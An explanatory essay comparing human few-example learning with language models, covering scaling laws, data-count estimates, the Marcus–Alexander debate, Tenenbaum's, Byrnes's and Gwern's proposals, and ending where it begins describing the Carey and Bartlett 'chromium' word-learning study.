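# Does the human brain have something beyond a language-model-like system that lets it learn from few examples?

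## What the question asks and what would answer it

People can learn from very few examples. Suppose a parent asks a three-year-old to put the colander in the sink, and the child sees a cup, a spoon and an unfamiliar bowl full of holes. The child will probably pick up the bowl, and may use the word correctly the next day. A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, can also use a made-up word correctly after reading it in one sentence. But it can do this only after training on trillions of words, many thousands of times more than the child has heard.

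Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about why people can learn from fewer examples than language models. Some think the brain has a mechanism that language models lack. Others think the brain is a similar kind of system on a much larger scale, or that it starts each task with better knowledge.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, and they store everything the model retains from training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

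During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that came next. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p was 0.5, the error is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. For each weight, the program works out whether a higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight very slightly in that direction. It repeats this for many batches of text. The steps have to be small because the model uses the same weights for every subject, and a large change to fit one example would damage what it had learned from others. This is one reason the method needs so many examples. Developers can predict the error of a planned model fairly well from a scaling law, a fitted formula based on the model's size and amount of training data.

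Developers first train a model at length on general text, which is called pretraining. They then train the weights further on a narrower set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Human ratings of the model's answers often guide this stage. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, the adjustments happen in big chunks before release. A user who praises an answer during a chat does not change the weights.

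A released model can still learn from its prompt, the text the user gives it, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt defines three invented words, the model can use them for the rest of the conversation. Its weights stay the same and only the activity inside the network changes, so the effect disappears once the model no longer has the text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. That is a conjecture, but it shows where the comparison with people becomes difficult. Language models do learn from few examples, but only temporarily, whereas a child who learns a word still knows it the next week.

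A "language-model-like system" means any network that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence and changes its connections slightly with each example. The items don't have to be words, so a brain could in principle be such a system, with sights, sounds and touch as its sequence.

### What counts as learning from few examples

Researchers use the same phrase for abilities that may have little to do with each other.

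One case is learning a first language. A newborn starts with no words, and the count of examples includes everything the child hears over several years. Young children hear roughly a few million words a year, so the total is many millions, which is small only compared with a language model's training data.

Learning from few examples can also mean picking up a new task quickly. Researchers call this few-shot learning when the learner gets a handful of examples, and one-shot learning when it gets only one. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but has already spent about seventeen years seeing, moving and watching traffic. Sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, therefore depends on where the count starts. If it starts at the first driving lesson, the teenager is extremely efficient, but the fair comparison is then with a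 model that has already been pretrained.

Remembering a single event, such as where you parked this morning, is a separate ability because it doesn't involve generalising. A computer file can hold such a record easily, but a neural network has to store it in shared weights immediately, without damaging what they already hold.

An explanation of one ability may not apply to the others. For example, a fast memory could fully explain how people remember where they parked but play no part in how they learn grammar.

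### Component, scale and prior knowledge

On the component view, the brain has a distinct mechanism, absent from a language-model-like system, that makes learning from few examples possible. Evidence for this view has to show that learning from few examples depends on that mechanism, because brains differ from computers in many ways and most of those differences could be irrelevant to this ability.

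On the scale view, a large enough network of the same kind as a language model would need as little data as a person does. The human brain has far more connections than most language models have weights, and larger models generally need less data to reach the same error. Researchers can study how far this effect extends through calculation as well as experiment.

The prior-knowledge view locates the difference in what the learner has at the start. People need few examples because evolution and earlier experience have already narrowed the possibilities. The word "colander" could, as far as one sentence goes, refer to the holes, the metal, the colour or anything round. A child who expects a new word to name a whole object, and expects it not to name the cup or the spoon, has almost no alternatives left. Probability theory expresses this in Bayes' rule:

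P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

A learner's confidence in a hypothesis after seeing data depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. If a word has 1,024 equally plausible meanings and each example rules out half of those that remain, the learner needs ten examples to identify the right one. If earlier experience has cut the list to four, the learner needs only two, even though the learning procedure is the same.

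An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from genes, the layout of a network or earlier learning. Developers can produce one deliberately through meta-learning, which means training a system on many small learning tasks until it learns new ones quickly.

The three views can all be true. A larger network may extract better prior knowledge from the same experience, and an evolved mechanism may itself provide prior knowledge, such as an inborn expectation that objects persist. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much each factor contributes to each of the abilities described above. It is a yes-or-no question only when someone claims that a specific ability is impossible without a specific component.

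### Which components might be missing

Proposals for the extra component fall into four groups.

- A fast memory store. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is necessary for forming lasting memories of single events. The Transformer article describes how it stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so that new information does not automatically overwrite the old. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that holds most general knowledge, changes its connections gradually, more as an artificial network does.
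- A different learning rule. The brain's connections might change in a way that extracts more from each experience than the small error-reducing steps described above.
- Deliberate reasoning. A person can work out what an example implies, test alternatives in thought, and so get from one case what a passive learner would need many to find. Recent language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so this component may no longer be absent from AI systems, although it does go beyond plain next-token prediction.
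- Built-in reward signals or world models. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval direct a child's attention to some experiences over others. A world model is an internal representation of how things behave that the learner can run forward to see what would happen. It may be present at birth, at least in outline, or it may develop through learning.

In a well-known dispute about world models in 2022, both sides tried to infer from language models' mistakes whether the models lacked a component or were just too small.

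### The exchange between Marcus and Alexander

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered badly. In one question, someone adds a trophy to two already on a table; GPT-2 gave the total as five. In *My Bet*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and he scored it 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander expected critics to keep finding tasks that models failed and that supposedly required real intelligence, and larger models of the same kind to succeed at them within a year or two. He conceded that this did not refute Marcus, because one could keep fixing a primitive chatbot's most obvious blunders without giving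 it anything like human intelligence.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the chance of a correct answer had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had changed at all. His colleague Ernest Davis had also found that Alexander repeated only the questions the older version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had started to get wrong. Over the full set, the improvement was much smaller. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4, then unreleased, within a day of using it.

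Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He compared the models with the brain by size. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the brain at 100 trillion, a figure he himself called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned poorly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He saw no basis here for concluding that a brain-sized system would fail.

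Alexander also questioned whether people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He observed that a five-year-old has all the parts of an adult's brain and does the same things less well. People accept absurd events in dreams, and adults make similar errors when they are not concentrating. Alexander proposed that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and builds up layers of abstraction to predict them better, and that some of the deepest layers amount to a world model. He noted that the brain can shift functions to other areas after damage, which suggests that experience shapes its tissue more than innate design does. He added that the roughly five million years since the split from chimpanzees were long enough to enlarge the brain but hardly long enough to evolve a new kind. This evidence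 is not strong, because the test involved one child and a short list of questions, and recovery after brain damage is often incomplete. Alexander put himself close to 50-50.

In his second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof, only evidence that other approaches deserved a serious look. Alexander passed this complaint on to his readers in *Open Thread 228*. Marcus gave a 90% probability that AI would need a paradigm shift to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, and 80% that the solution would include the manipulation of explicit symbols. Alexander gave 60% and 34%. Marcus also said AI was missing a long-term memory that stores models of a changing world and allows reliable retrieval. He acknowledged that he might be right about the need for a shift but wrong about which one.

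So the two disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggested. But their evidence has a serious gap on the question of few-example learning, because GPT-3 was both larger than GPT-2 and trained on much more text. Marcus attributed the improvement mainly to the extra text. If he was right, the better scores don't show whether size reduces the need for data, as the scale view requires. Only a comparison of larger and smaller models trained on the same data can separate the effect of size from that of extra text.

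Progress since 2022 does not settle the matter either, because developers have changed more than the models' size. In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning as separate landmarks after the basic language model. He argues that one should ask how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. By his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but abandon language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The same question applies to the brain. A memory store attached to a predictive network would be a modest addition, but a different learning rule throughout the cortex would mean that the brain was never a language-model-like system.

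### Tenenbaum's case for built-in world models

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who has spent some twenty-five years modeling thought as probabilistic inference, takes a firmer position than either in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He argues that intelligence starts with the capacity to represent the state of the world, infer the likely effects of possible actions and choose among those actions. In his view, brains have this capacity from the start, which is why they can learn so much from so little. Language comes later and multiplies what the capacity can do. He contrasts this "growing up" with the "scaling up" of the AI industry, which starts with pattern prediction and hopes that world models will emerge.

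His most direct evidence against the scale view comes from mice. A mouse has no language, no large body of training data, and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet it works out how to move and handle objects in new situations. If few-example learning depended on sheer size, mice should be bad at it. Their ability is easier to reconcile with the prior-knowledge view, since rodents have had a very long time to evolve abilities for moving around and finding food.

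Tenenbaum also cites the uneven abilities of current AI. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Marcus used this type of evidence in 2022. Its weakness is that the next model may not have the same failure.

Comparing methods gives stronger evidence. Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested models that process both images and text on pictures of stacked blocks. The models could name the blocks' colours, but their judgments of whether a stack would stand matched people's poorly. An older program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick matches people's judgments closely. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with approximate physics, much as a video game does. It needs no examples of stable and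 unstable towers, and the same simulation can answer new questions, such as whether more red or more yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table.

The program shows that a learner with a good world model can perform a task without being trained on it. It does not explain how a child gets such a model, because Battaglia and Hamrick wrote the program's model. Tenenbaum acknowledges that in every domain where such models predict people's reasoning well, scientists wrote at least some of the code, which nobody does for a child. His group is now working on systems that build a small world model for each new situation, using a language model for background knowledge. He describes the results as preliminary and leaves open whether the brain works this way.

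### Byrnes's case for a different learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, also believes that language models lack something essential, but in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he takes nearly the opposite view of what the brain starts with. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins in a random state. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. Nobody knows how it works, and the dozens of existing theories contradict each other. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation with the abilities of a real cortex, and that existing simulations fall far short of this.

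He then argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple. It has to be specified in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design produced farming, science and computers, which natural selection cannot have prepared it for. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He guesses that a system with this core could train from scratch to human level on roughly one consumer graphics card, though he doesn't defend that estimate in the essay.

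Alexander used the same short time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split to argue for scale. In that time, the human brain is unlikely to have gained much new machinery. But the short time doesn't show whether the machinery apes already had resembles a language model, which is what the two disagree about.

Byrnes also makes a more specific argument about the difference between weights and prompts. In the discussion of Byrnes (2026), *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed. It is then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked difficult questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it will fail. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors before understanding matrices. A model produces each token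 in a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something. For the next token, it must make sense of the textbooks again with the same weights. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would come to understand pages that had made no sense to her at first.

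Another participant disagreed, arguing that each token a model writes carries a conclusion from its last layers back to its first, so a long series of written steps is not subject to the limit of a single pass. The participant added that further training might teach a model to write notes that its own early layers can use quickly. Byrnes answered that the notes are only more text, and that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Both expected current models to fail but disagreed about future ones. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. His prediction is about deep new concepts, so a model that failed at linear algebra could still easily learn a new word or a simple rule from its prompt.

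### Predictions for four tests

Tenenbaum and Byrnes both hold versions of the component view, but they would disagree about a newborn. Evidence that some component exists supports neither version unless it identifies the component. The tests below can at least separate the component view from its rivals, though none is decisive alone. For example, if people still learn quickly after an experimenter removes their prior knowledge, the cause could be a special mechanism or a larger network. The predictions are for each view in its pure form, and a combination of views would predict something in between.

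| Test | Component view | Scale view | Prior-knowledge view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective brain damage | Loss of one structure ends a form of quick learning and leaves older knowledge intact | Learning declines with the amount of tissue lost, wherever it was | Learning slows mainly in areas where the damage has destroyed relevant knowledge |
| Larger models on fixed data | Gains level off well short of people | Gains continue until a large enough model matches people | Size helps somewhat; better starting knowledge helps more |
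| Removing people's prior knowledge | People still learn much faster than a standard network | People still learn faster, because their network is larger | Most of the human advantage disappears |
| Small-brained animals | Animals that have the mechanism learn from one or a few trials | Quick learning becomes rarer as brains get smaller | Animals learn quickly what evolution has prepared them for, and other things slowly |

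## How much data people and models use, and whether size could close the gap

People hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, by the estimate of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by the age of eighteen, which makes 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions for the largest current models. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much text as the person. Patel's own summary, "close to a million fold", needs a training set at the top of his range. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but that makes no difference to a gap this wide.)

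In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that children are exposed to up to roughly a million spoken words a month, or 100,000 for those who hear very little. His highest estimate for adults also includes reading two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
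| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | Frank |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | Frank |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | Frank |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | Frank |
| Person reaching adulthood | 200 million | Patel |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | Frank |
| Largest current models | Tens to hundreds of trillions | Patel |

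*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people need 10 million to 100 million words, which fits Frank's range for a young child. Frank estimated that models use 1,000 to 100,000 times as much data as people. His comparison used models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens. By Patel's figures, the largest training sets have since grown at least several times over.

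The low figures in the table matter most. Frank points out that a child who has heard little speech can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. This ability can't depend on the tens of millions of additional words that other children hear.

Models use more data than people partly because they learn more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, observes that even a poor language model knows far more facts than any one person. Some of the trillions of training tokens therefore cover law, chemistry and dozens of languages that the average adult never learns. But developers can't get a person's abilities from the amount of text a person encounters just by leaving that material out. Griffiths and colleagues report that models trained on 10 to 100 million words have much less impressive linguistic abilities.

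### Whether the senses make up the difference

A count of words leaves out what children see, touch and do. The retina of one eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, which adds up to almost 4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of eighteen. A model trained on fifteen trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, gets 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this measure, the teenager has had about sixteen times as much data as the model.

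Gwern considers the raw bit rate meaningless because most sensory input is predictable. A person looking at a screen in a room receives millions of bits every second and learns almost nothing from most of them. He notes that researchers who try to measure an image's content usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models learn images easily. In programs that generate images from text, the part that processes the text is often much larger than the part that generates the image.

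Patel counts tokens too, and estimates that a person has taken in tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood, including input from the senses. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had 150 times as much data as a person. Counting only words, it has had 75,000 times as much. So redundancy weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

The abilities of blind people are better evidence, because vision supplies nearly all of the raw sensory data and people born blind go without it. Patel writes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern is more guarded and says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Neither bases this on a particular experiment, but there are clear individual cases. Helen Keller lost her sight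 and hearing at nineteen months and later took a degree at Radcliffe College. Her case shows that a person can manage without most of the usual volume of data. It doesn't show that a mind can do without the senses, because she still had touch, smell and taste, and had already seen and heard for a year and a half.

Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words but are still fully intelligent. This point is weaker because signing is also language, and a deaf child in a signing family may get about as much language as a hearing child does.

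The kind of sensory experience children have could also help, regardless of the amount. Frank suggests that sensory experience gives many words a concrete meaning. A child who has handled cups for a year only has to attach the word "cup" to something familiar, while a model trained on text has to work out what a cup is from the sentences around the word. This explanation relies on prior knowledge, so the bit counts are not evidence for or against it. Some evidence from machines does count against it. Gwern (2024, revised 2025) says that adding images has done little to change how fast models improve with data, and that training on robotics data has not improved models at other tasks.

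Children may also get better data. Frank notes that adults simplify what they say to a child and the child takes part in the conversation. Children can also choose what to explore. In theory, a learner who picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them, and Gwern accepts that this could account for the whole gap. He doubts it does, because children choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. His evidence is casual observation, and a child may get more from a hundredth viewing than adults realize. But if he is right, children learn from even fewer different words and scenes than the totals suggest.

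### Whether evolution did the training in advance

Another objection is that the comparison starts counting human data too late. Evolution has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years, and a newborn inherits the result, while a language model starts from random weights.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, compared with terabytes for a frontier model. Even 3 gigabytes is more than the genome needs. It has about 3 billion letters, and each letter takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the entire body. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its neurons), the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them, so it can't list their strengths as a file of weights does.

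A genome can still specify a good deal:

- how brain regions connect, since one growth rule can lay down billions of connections;
- the settings of the learning process, such as how readily connections change and at what age;
- what the brain treats as an error or a reward, which Patel calls its loss functions;
- a few expectations about the world. Frank describes the theory that infants have inborn "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events.

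Patel thinks evolution mainly provided the settings and the loss functions, and that the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime. He says the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions more important than the settings.

Some animals clearly inherit more than settings. Certain prey animals walk within minutes or hours of birth, although Gwern notes that twitching in the womb gives them some practice. Gwern doubts that evolution gives people much useful knowledge, partly because human babies can't crawl for their first 5,000 hours. But babies' muscles are also immature, so late crawling is weak evidence about learning words or rules.

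The genome is too small to hold inherited knowledge in bulk, but this is only weak evidence against the prior-knowledge view, because a useful expectation takes up very little room. In the earlier example of a word with 1,024 possible meanings, prior knowledge reduced the number of examples needed from ten to two, and an inborn preference for whole objects could do the same for thousands of words. Griffiths and colleagues argue that models need so much text because they lack human inductive biases, and they mention that babies seem ready to track objects and infer causes. Nobody has shown that a short list of such biases would reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands. Patel also objects that counting people's examples only after they have prior knowledge can't fully explain the gap, because pretrained models still need a great deal of data for each new skill.

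### What the Chinchilla formula gives for an infinite network

The scale view can be checked by calculation. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a scaling law that they had fitted to many training runs. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they trained:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the error due to limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b from the training runs.

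A larger model reduces only the size term. Developers can then train it on less data, letting the data term rise until the total error is back where it was. Patel argues that there is soon a limit to how much data this can save, because the size term can't fall below zero.

To see how much data it saves, start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest error for the computing power spent. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers raise N by 1% and lower D by 1%, the cost stays the same, the size term falls by about a% of itself and the data term rises by about b% of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel out:

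a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term therefore equals b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now let the network become infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same total error when

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

which means that the data requirement falls by a factor of

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published values a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the factor is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel gives as roughly 10. A and B cancel, so the factor is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 trillion to perform as well if it were infinitely large. That is still almost 9,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

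Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and one recent refit supports him. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models on a different collection of text and got different exponents, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435, but the factor is again 8.5. Their error ranges allow factors from about 6 to 13. To cut the data needed by a factor of 1,000 with b at 0.28, a would have to be about 0.05. Error would then fall so slowly with size that only an unimaginably large network could achieve that reduction.

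How much data a larger model would save depends more on the starting point than on the exponents. A compute-optimal model has about 20 training tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one for much longer, on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. With the published values A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084. Most of its avoidable error comes from being small, so enlarging it helps a lot. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.259 without increasing the total error. It would need about 270 billion tokens, or 55 times less data, which is still over 1,300 times what a person hears and reads.

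It is close, though, to Patel's count of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens with the senses included. A defender of the scale view could argue that a child's full sensory experience gives a huge network all the data it needs, but this is true only if a token of sight or sound reduces error on text as much as a token of text does. Nothing in the formula supports that assumption, and the argument implies that blind people have far too little data. The case against the scale view therefore depends on the evidence about blind people as well as the algebra.

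### Synapses and parameters

An infinite network is only a limiting case. Nobody knows how many parameters the brain is equivalent to, so we can't say how much data a brain-sized network would save.

Patel uses 100 trillion synapses for the brain, a figure Alexander called irresponsible, and roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. Even the number of synapses is uncertain. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each it would have between 16 and 160 trillion synapses.

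How many parameters one synapse is equivalent to is even more uncertain. It could be more than one, because the branches of a neuron seem to do some processing of their own before their signals combine. Gwern says many neuroscience results are taken to put the number in the thousands. It could also be less than one, because synapses are noisy and so each probably stores only a few bits. A language model also applies the same weights at every position in a text, while the brain needs separate connections for each part of the visual field. And much of the brain controls movement and the body, and may contribute little to learning words or rules.

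Comparing the abilities of GPT-3 and the brain doesn't settle how many parameters a synapse is worth. Alexander's comparison counts one parameter per synapse, which makes GPT-3 a thousandth of the size of a brain. If each synapse is worth thousands of parameters, GPT-3 was far smaller. Gwern doubts that GPT-3 knew or could do less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, and considers a thousandth more plausible. But if a thousandth is right and each synapse is worth thousands of parameters, the brain would be using its extra capacity very wastefully. Gwern also notes that developers can shrink a trained network by orders of magnitude with little loss, which suggests that many of its parameters were never needed.

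Uncertainty about how many parameters a synapse is worth has a limited effect on how much of the data gap size could close. On Patel's figures, the brain is 20 times larger than a frontier model. If the model is compute-optimal, the Chinchilla formula implies that a network 20 times its size would need about 4.5 times less data to match it. If each synapse is worth a thousand parameters, the brain is 20,000 times larger, and a network that size would need about 8 times less data. Under the formula, the saving cannot exceed 8.5 times, however large the network.

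### What the calculation takes for granted

The result holds only if:

- developers keep training models in the same way, so that the constants stay the same;
- the model sees nearly all of its text only once;
- the formula still works for networks far larger than any that researchers used to fit it;
- error on text is a good measure of the abilities in question.

Error on text is a poor measure of what people learn. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people outperform it on most other tests. So a person who has heard 200 million words has not reached the error of a model trained on 15 trillion. The factor of 8.5 compares two models with the same error, so it can't be used to calculate how much data a huge network would need to think as well as a person. But this doesn't help the scale view much,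 because lower error on text is the main benefit that the scaling laws predict from a larger network.

The formula also becomes unreliable when data is scarce, as it is for people. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identifies three faults. As the amount of different text shrinks, the predicted error grows without limit, when it should level off at the error of a model that has learned nothing. The formula does not account for overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. It also does not distinguish a thousand different sentences from one sentence seen a thousand times.

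People go over the same material repeatedly, both in life and in memory, and models can too. Qin and colleagues estimated what fraction of a fresh token each repeated or paraphrased token is worth, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Beyond a certain point, further repetition added almost nothing. Larger models reached that point sooner and gained less from repetition overall. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repetition eventually does harm, which they modelled as an overfitting penalty added to the error. Strong weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder, reduced the penalty's coefficient by about 70%.

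Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens. Reducing the data increased error more for the larger models, whereas the formula predicts the same increase for every size. If this pattern continues, the formula overstates how much a very large network would gain from its size when trained on only as much text as a person encounters.

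### Training on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing the scale view with a human amount of data. They asked how good a model can get when data is fixed but computing power is unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person.

With standard training, size didn't help for long. The researchers chose the best number of repetitions for each model, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than the one with 600 million. They then changed the settings. The larger models needed about thirty times the usual weight decay, and once they had it, error fell steadily as size increased:

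L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. The exponent of 1.02 is three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so better training made size more useful. Patel's argument assumes that this kind of change doesn't happen. But with a high exponent, the benefit of size also runs out sooner. An infinite network would have an error of 3.43, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of that. That model did as well as standard training would with 2.09 times as much text, and an infinite one would do as well as standard training with 2.29 times as much.

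The researchers gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, combined this way, improved performance as much as training on 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise this to 5.17 times. They expect similar gains with larger datasets, but they measured only up to 1.6 billion tokens and warn that the fitted curves are noisy.

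The researchers kept most of the benefit without a large network. They had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained one new model of that size on the generated and original text together. The new model kept 83% of the improvement. Much of the apparent advantage of size may therefore come from using more computation on each example, which a brain could also do.

They found a larger effect when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the default settings averaged 39.2%. The researchers reported a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. Some of that reduction came from replacing poor default settings, and the model had already finished its pretraining, so the result fits the prior-knowledge view at least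 as well as the scale view.

Savings of 2 to 17 times are valuable to developers, but people and models differ by a factor of at least tens of thousands in words alone. The experiments stop at 1.4 billion parameters per model, about 70,000 times fewer than 100 trillion, so something different could still happen in much larger networks.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suggests that the brain does learn differently. He believes current models too easily learn to predict their training text by memorising it and picking up statistical shortcuts. This works well on similar text, but keeps them from finding the simpler underlying rule that would also work elsewhere. In his view, the brain avoids this because it is enormous relative to the amount of data it gets and changes its connections in large steps. These steps keep throwing it out of solutions based on memorising, which he calls catapulting,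 until it reaches one that generalises.

He draws on an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on simple arithmetic problems, and it soon gets all the training problems right but nearly all new ones wrong. If they keep training it for long enough, it sometimes starts to get the new problems right too. By then it has replaced its memorised answers with a method for solving the problems. Strong weight decay makes this more likely.

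To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern would build a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and train it on about 100 million words chosen for variety and free of repetition. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, would repeatedly rise to very high values and fall again. He expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training and retain few facts, then become good at many things at once. He thinks this pattern could also explain why people forget their early childhood and why children develop in spurts.

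Gwern's proposal only partly fits the scale view. His network would be larger but of the ordinary kind, and it would change its connections a lot with each example, whereas a language-model-like system changes them only slightly. If he is right, a larger network is necessary but wouldn't help without these larger changes.

Gwern suggests testing the idea without building the full model, starting with arithmetic, where a small model trained on ordinary text learns a mixture of memorised answers and rough tricks. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare many training schedules on those alone. They would look for a schedule under which error on these problems falls faster as training grows, which means a better exponent in the scaling law, even if the average score is worse. Then they would examine the network's internals to check whether it had learned a real method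 of calculation. He proposes a similar test with image classifiers. If he is right, even a small classifier trained for a long time on an unusual schedule might resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

Gwern rates his own proposal "unlikely". He knows of essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. He cites Kim and colleagues' results as consistent with his view, because they also favour heavy regularisation (measures against memorising, such as weight decay), more parameters and many repetitions. But their models' error fell smoothly towards a limit, with no sudden improvement. There may be no such improvement to find, or their models may have been too small and their learning-rate schedules too ordinary to produce one.

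The idea is hard to refute because Gwern expects early results to be poor even if he is right, so a supporter could blame any failure on the settings or on stopping too soon. A failure in the arithmetic test would be harder to explain away like this, because small models need so little compute that researchers can train them for a very long time on hundreds of different schedules.

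## Experiments on people who learn from a few examples

To measure how much a child learns from hearing a word once, researchers have to teach her a word she can't already know, control how often she hears it, and test her later. Adding up all the words she hears over several years doesn't show this.

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) introduced 19 three-year-olds at nursery school to the word "chromium", which they used for olive green. While setting up for snacks, a teacher took a child aside, pointed out two trays and asked for the chromium one, "not the red one". The child could get this right just by avoiding the red tray, and had no reason to think she was supposed to be learning anything. Seven to ten days later, a researcher showed her nine colours and asked her to pick out the chromium one, to name olive and to say whether chromium was a colour.

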